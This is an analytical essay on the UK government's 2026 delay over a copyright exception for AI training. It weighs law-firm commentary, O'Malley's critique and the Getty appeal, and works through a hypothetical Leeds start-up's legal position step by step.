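Even a short delay in changing the law can have a lasting effect on where companies train their models, because companies can't put off decisions for as long as ministers can. Suppose a start-up in Bristol signs a three-year contract for servers in Virginia in the summer of 2026 and hires engineers there to run them. If Parliament passes a copyright exception in 2027, the start-up won't move the work back to the UK straight away, and by the time the contract ends in 2029 it may not want to.

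Oliver Howley, a partner at the law firm Proskauer, says this is starting to happen. In Proskauer's *The UK’s Copyright Report* (2026), he says clients already consider copyright when deciding where to invest and operate. This is better evidence than a poll about hypothetical projects because it describes decisions companies are making. But Howley favours an exception, names no client and doesn't say that any client chose another country because of copyright.

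His evidence is more about the strictness of British law than about the delay. If ministers had firmly ruled out an exception on 18 March, his clients would have had at least as much reason to look elsewhere. Delay does a separate harm, because a company may put off buying licences in the hope that it will soon be able to copy the same works for free. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, similarly said in May that ruling out any reform that removed the incentive to license would help the licensing market to flourish.

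A start-up that wants to obey the law may also find few licences to buy. Howley noted that the Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses copying from books and magazines, was developing a collective licence for generative AI training, but no such licence was in operation in March. He thought it a "significant bet" to rely on licensing before the system existed. Waiting seems to me to harm small companies most by leaving them without either an exception that lets them copy the works or a blanket licence they can buy.

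Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) stresses a different problem. Developers don't know how much they will eventually have to disclose about their training data, which the law firm thinks could discourage them from focusing on the British market. The risk depends on what ministers require. Large developers already publish summaries for the EU, so a similar British rule would add little work, but having to list every web address would add a lot. The article also quotes Lord Holmes, a peer who wants a general AI bill, calling wait and see "the perspective of the spectator, not the player".

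### O'Malley's "worst possible position"

James O'Malley, who writes a newsletter on politics and technology, made the angriest case against the decision in his April 2026 essay *Britain seems to have taken the worst possible position*. He compared the dispute to the Brexit argument over the Irish border, in which politicians spent years avoiding a choice between two unpopular options.

Under the Berne Convention of 1886 and later agreements, countries recognise one another's copyright, but no treaty sets a common rule for AI training. A developer can therefore train on British works in a country that allows it, and O'Malley argues that Britain is too small to persuade the United States and China to change their rules. He adds that even if ministers could shield every British film and song, AI would still change what people watch and how studios make it. He concludes that a strict rule would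 lose Britain AI business without protecting its creators. He would let companies train in Britain and spend some of the proceeds on the arts.

He is probably right that British law alone can't keep British works out of foreign models. But American law is less settled than he suggests, since copyright owners are still suing there and sometimes win. He also says that ministers and the mayor of London were trying to persuade Anthropic to move its headquarters to London, and that the company would be less likely to come if training its models in Britain could get it into legal trouble. But Anthropic could move its headquarters and keep training in America, much as Google DeepMind develops models from London and trains them abroad.

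The choice is also less binary than he says. According to Simmons & Simmons, one alternative the government is examining would combine a broad exception with a statutory licence or levy, similar to an idea under study in India. Developers could train on copyrighted works without permission but would have to pay. O'Malley doubts that anyone could trace an answer to the works that influenced it, just as a person can't say where they learned each thing they know about the First World War. A levy on sales wouldn't require such tracing, though someone would still have to decide how to divide the money.

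The essay also doesn't quite support its title. O'Malley explains why he thinks a strict rule is bad, but by his own reasoning a permanent strict rule would be worse than the present delay, which still allows an exception later.

### Is the law really uncertain?

Developers and rights holders often disagree about this because they mean different things by "uncertain". Rights holders consider the law certain if anyone can find out what it requires today. The government now largely agrees with them. In its May reply to the Lords committee, it wrote that developers must get licences "unless they can show an existing copyright exception applies", according to Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. Simmons & Simmons, which dislikes the delay, also says copying protected works for commercial training in Britain will continue to require a licence.

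Howley calls the environment "legally uncertain", but he also says developers need to clear the rights in advance, which is a fairly definite rule. His real objection is that they can't do it. Clients he has advised tried to build licensing programmes but struggled to identify owners, agree terms and deal with different countries' laws for even a fraction of the text a large model needs. In its response to the Lords committee's report, techUK asked for "more clarity around how to incentivise text and data mining", which is more a request for a different policy than for an explanation of the current one.

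Companies have a better complaint about the future. Nobody can tell an investor whether a start-up will still need licences in 2029, and the March decision prolonged that doubt. Enforcement is also unpredictable. Because developers needn't disclose their training data, a company that copies without permission may never face a claim, which puts competitors that follow the law and pay for licences at a cost disadvantage.

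There are also real gaps in the law itself. They are easiest to see in a particular case.

### A start-up that fine-tunes an American model

A hypothetical company in Leeds wants to sell an AI assistant to heating engineers. It downloads an American language model, scrapes thousands of articles from British trade websites, and fine-tunes the model on them using a server in Leeds. When an engineer asks a question, the product also looks up current web pages. The company has no licences for the articles or the web pages.

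| Step | Does present law allow it? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Download the American model | Yes, if the model contains no protected works | Provisional, because of Getty's appeal |
| Scrape and store the articles | No | Fairly settled, though no UK court has ruled on AI training |
| Fine-tune the model on them | Probably not | Fairly settled; the temporary-copies exception might cover some fleeting copies |
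| Sell the fine-tuned model | Perhaps, if it hasn't memorised the articles | Open |
| Look up web pages for customers | Often not | Open, especially on when a site has implied permission |
| Keep the list of articles private | Yes | Settled until Parliament adds a disclosure duty |

The download looks safe because the High Court ruled for Stability AI. But according to Slaughter and May, Getty argued that downloading a model trained abroad counts as importing it. If Getty wins its appeal, the Leeds company could be an importer too.

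A start-up might still have a defence. Popple and Acton (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, note that Getty must also show that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that the model was an infringing copy. Today the start-up could plausibly say it has no reason to believe this about an American model, but that would be harder to say after a Getty victory.

Lawyers disagree about how much the appeal will settle. Popple and Acton say it won't address whether Stable Diffusion stores copies of the works it was trained on. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, expected that question to come up. The question matters to the Leeds company because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

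The appeal might partly clarify the law on scraping and training in Britain, although Getty abandoned its claim about those. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* points out that if the judges accept Getty's reading of "infringing copy", they will have to decide whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed copyright.

It is less clear whether the company could lawfully sell the fine-tuned model. The High Court's reasoning suggests that it could, even if it broke the law in training the model, but that case concerned an image model from abroad. Either way, the trade publishers could sue over the articles that the company copied onto its server.

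So the law is clearest about the step that matters most to this company, scraping the articles, which it may not do without permission. The open questions would matter more to a competitor that had licensed its articles but still had to worry about the American model its product was built on.

### What lawyers tell developers to do

RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* (2026), written in June for large technology companies, advises them to assume that training and fine-tuning in Britain need a licence or a valid exception. The law firm suggests that they record which datasets they used and where the training took place, make their crawlers identify themselves, and log what the crawlers visit. It also suggests that they have a way to answer questions from rights holders and, where feasible, obey machine-readable requests not to train.

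Simmons & Simmons tells developers to prepare for a duty to disclose the types of data they used and the countries where they trained their models. It expects British rules to require at least as much disclosure as the EU's.

This advice also makes sense for a small company, because keeping records from the start is much cheaper than reconstructing them later, and the same records would help it sell in the EU. But good records don't make unlicensed copying lawful. If the Leeds company followed RPC's advice on logs but ignored the advice on licences, its logs could be used as evidence in a claim against it.

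### What happened after March

The *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (2026) came out on 15 May. Ministers had no current plans to amend copyright legislation, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*, but Slaughter and May noted that they did not rule out a broad copyright exception. They kept the summer date for the consultation on digital replicas and the autumn date for the labelling taskforce's interim report, but gave no date for their review of how creators can control their work online.

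Keeley welcomed the government's decision to drop its preference for an opt-out, but asked ministers to rule out a new exception for commercial research and to make transparency a legal duty for large developers. She also suggested using the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests public money in British AI companies, to require those companies to respect copyright and disclose more. Some start-ups could then face stricter terms without any change in the law.

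Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. The following month, Keeley (2026), in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*, urged him to look at her committee's conclusions. On 27 August, his government replied to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which had more than 10,000 signatures and asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government restated the March position that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable and would support the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy. It also said its review would consider a disclosure duty, but did not commit to one.

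It became less clear who was in charge. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade wrote the reply to the petition. By September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, was writing from the Cabinet Office, and the minister for the creative industries was in a third department. In her House of Commons letter of 13 October, Caroline Dinenage asked ministers to say by 30 October who had the lead. No published reply has been found.

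Several of the promised items also seem to be late. The consultation on digital replicas had not begun when Dinenage wrote, and there has been no sign of it since. There is also no sign of the labelling taskforce's interim report or the review of creators' control. SCL reported in May that the government had already set up the taskforce, but in October Dinenage was still asking the government about its progress in setting one up. It is unclear whether the government has published a new AI Sector Study, its survey of the size and make-up of the industry.

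For AI companies, the review of creators' control matters most of these because it could lead to a disclosure duty. None of them would settle whether a start-up may train on copyright works without a licence. The government said in March that it would gather more evidence on that question, but has set no public deadline. The latest known positions of techUK and the Startup Coalition are their comments on the March decision.
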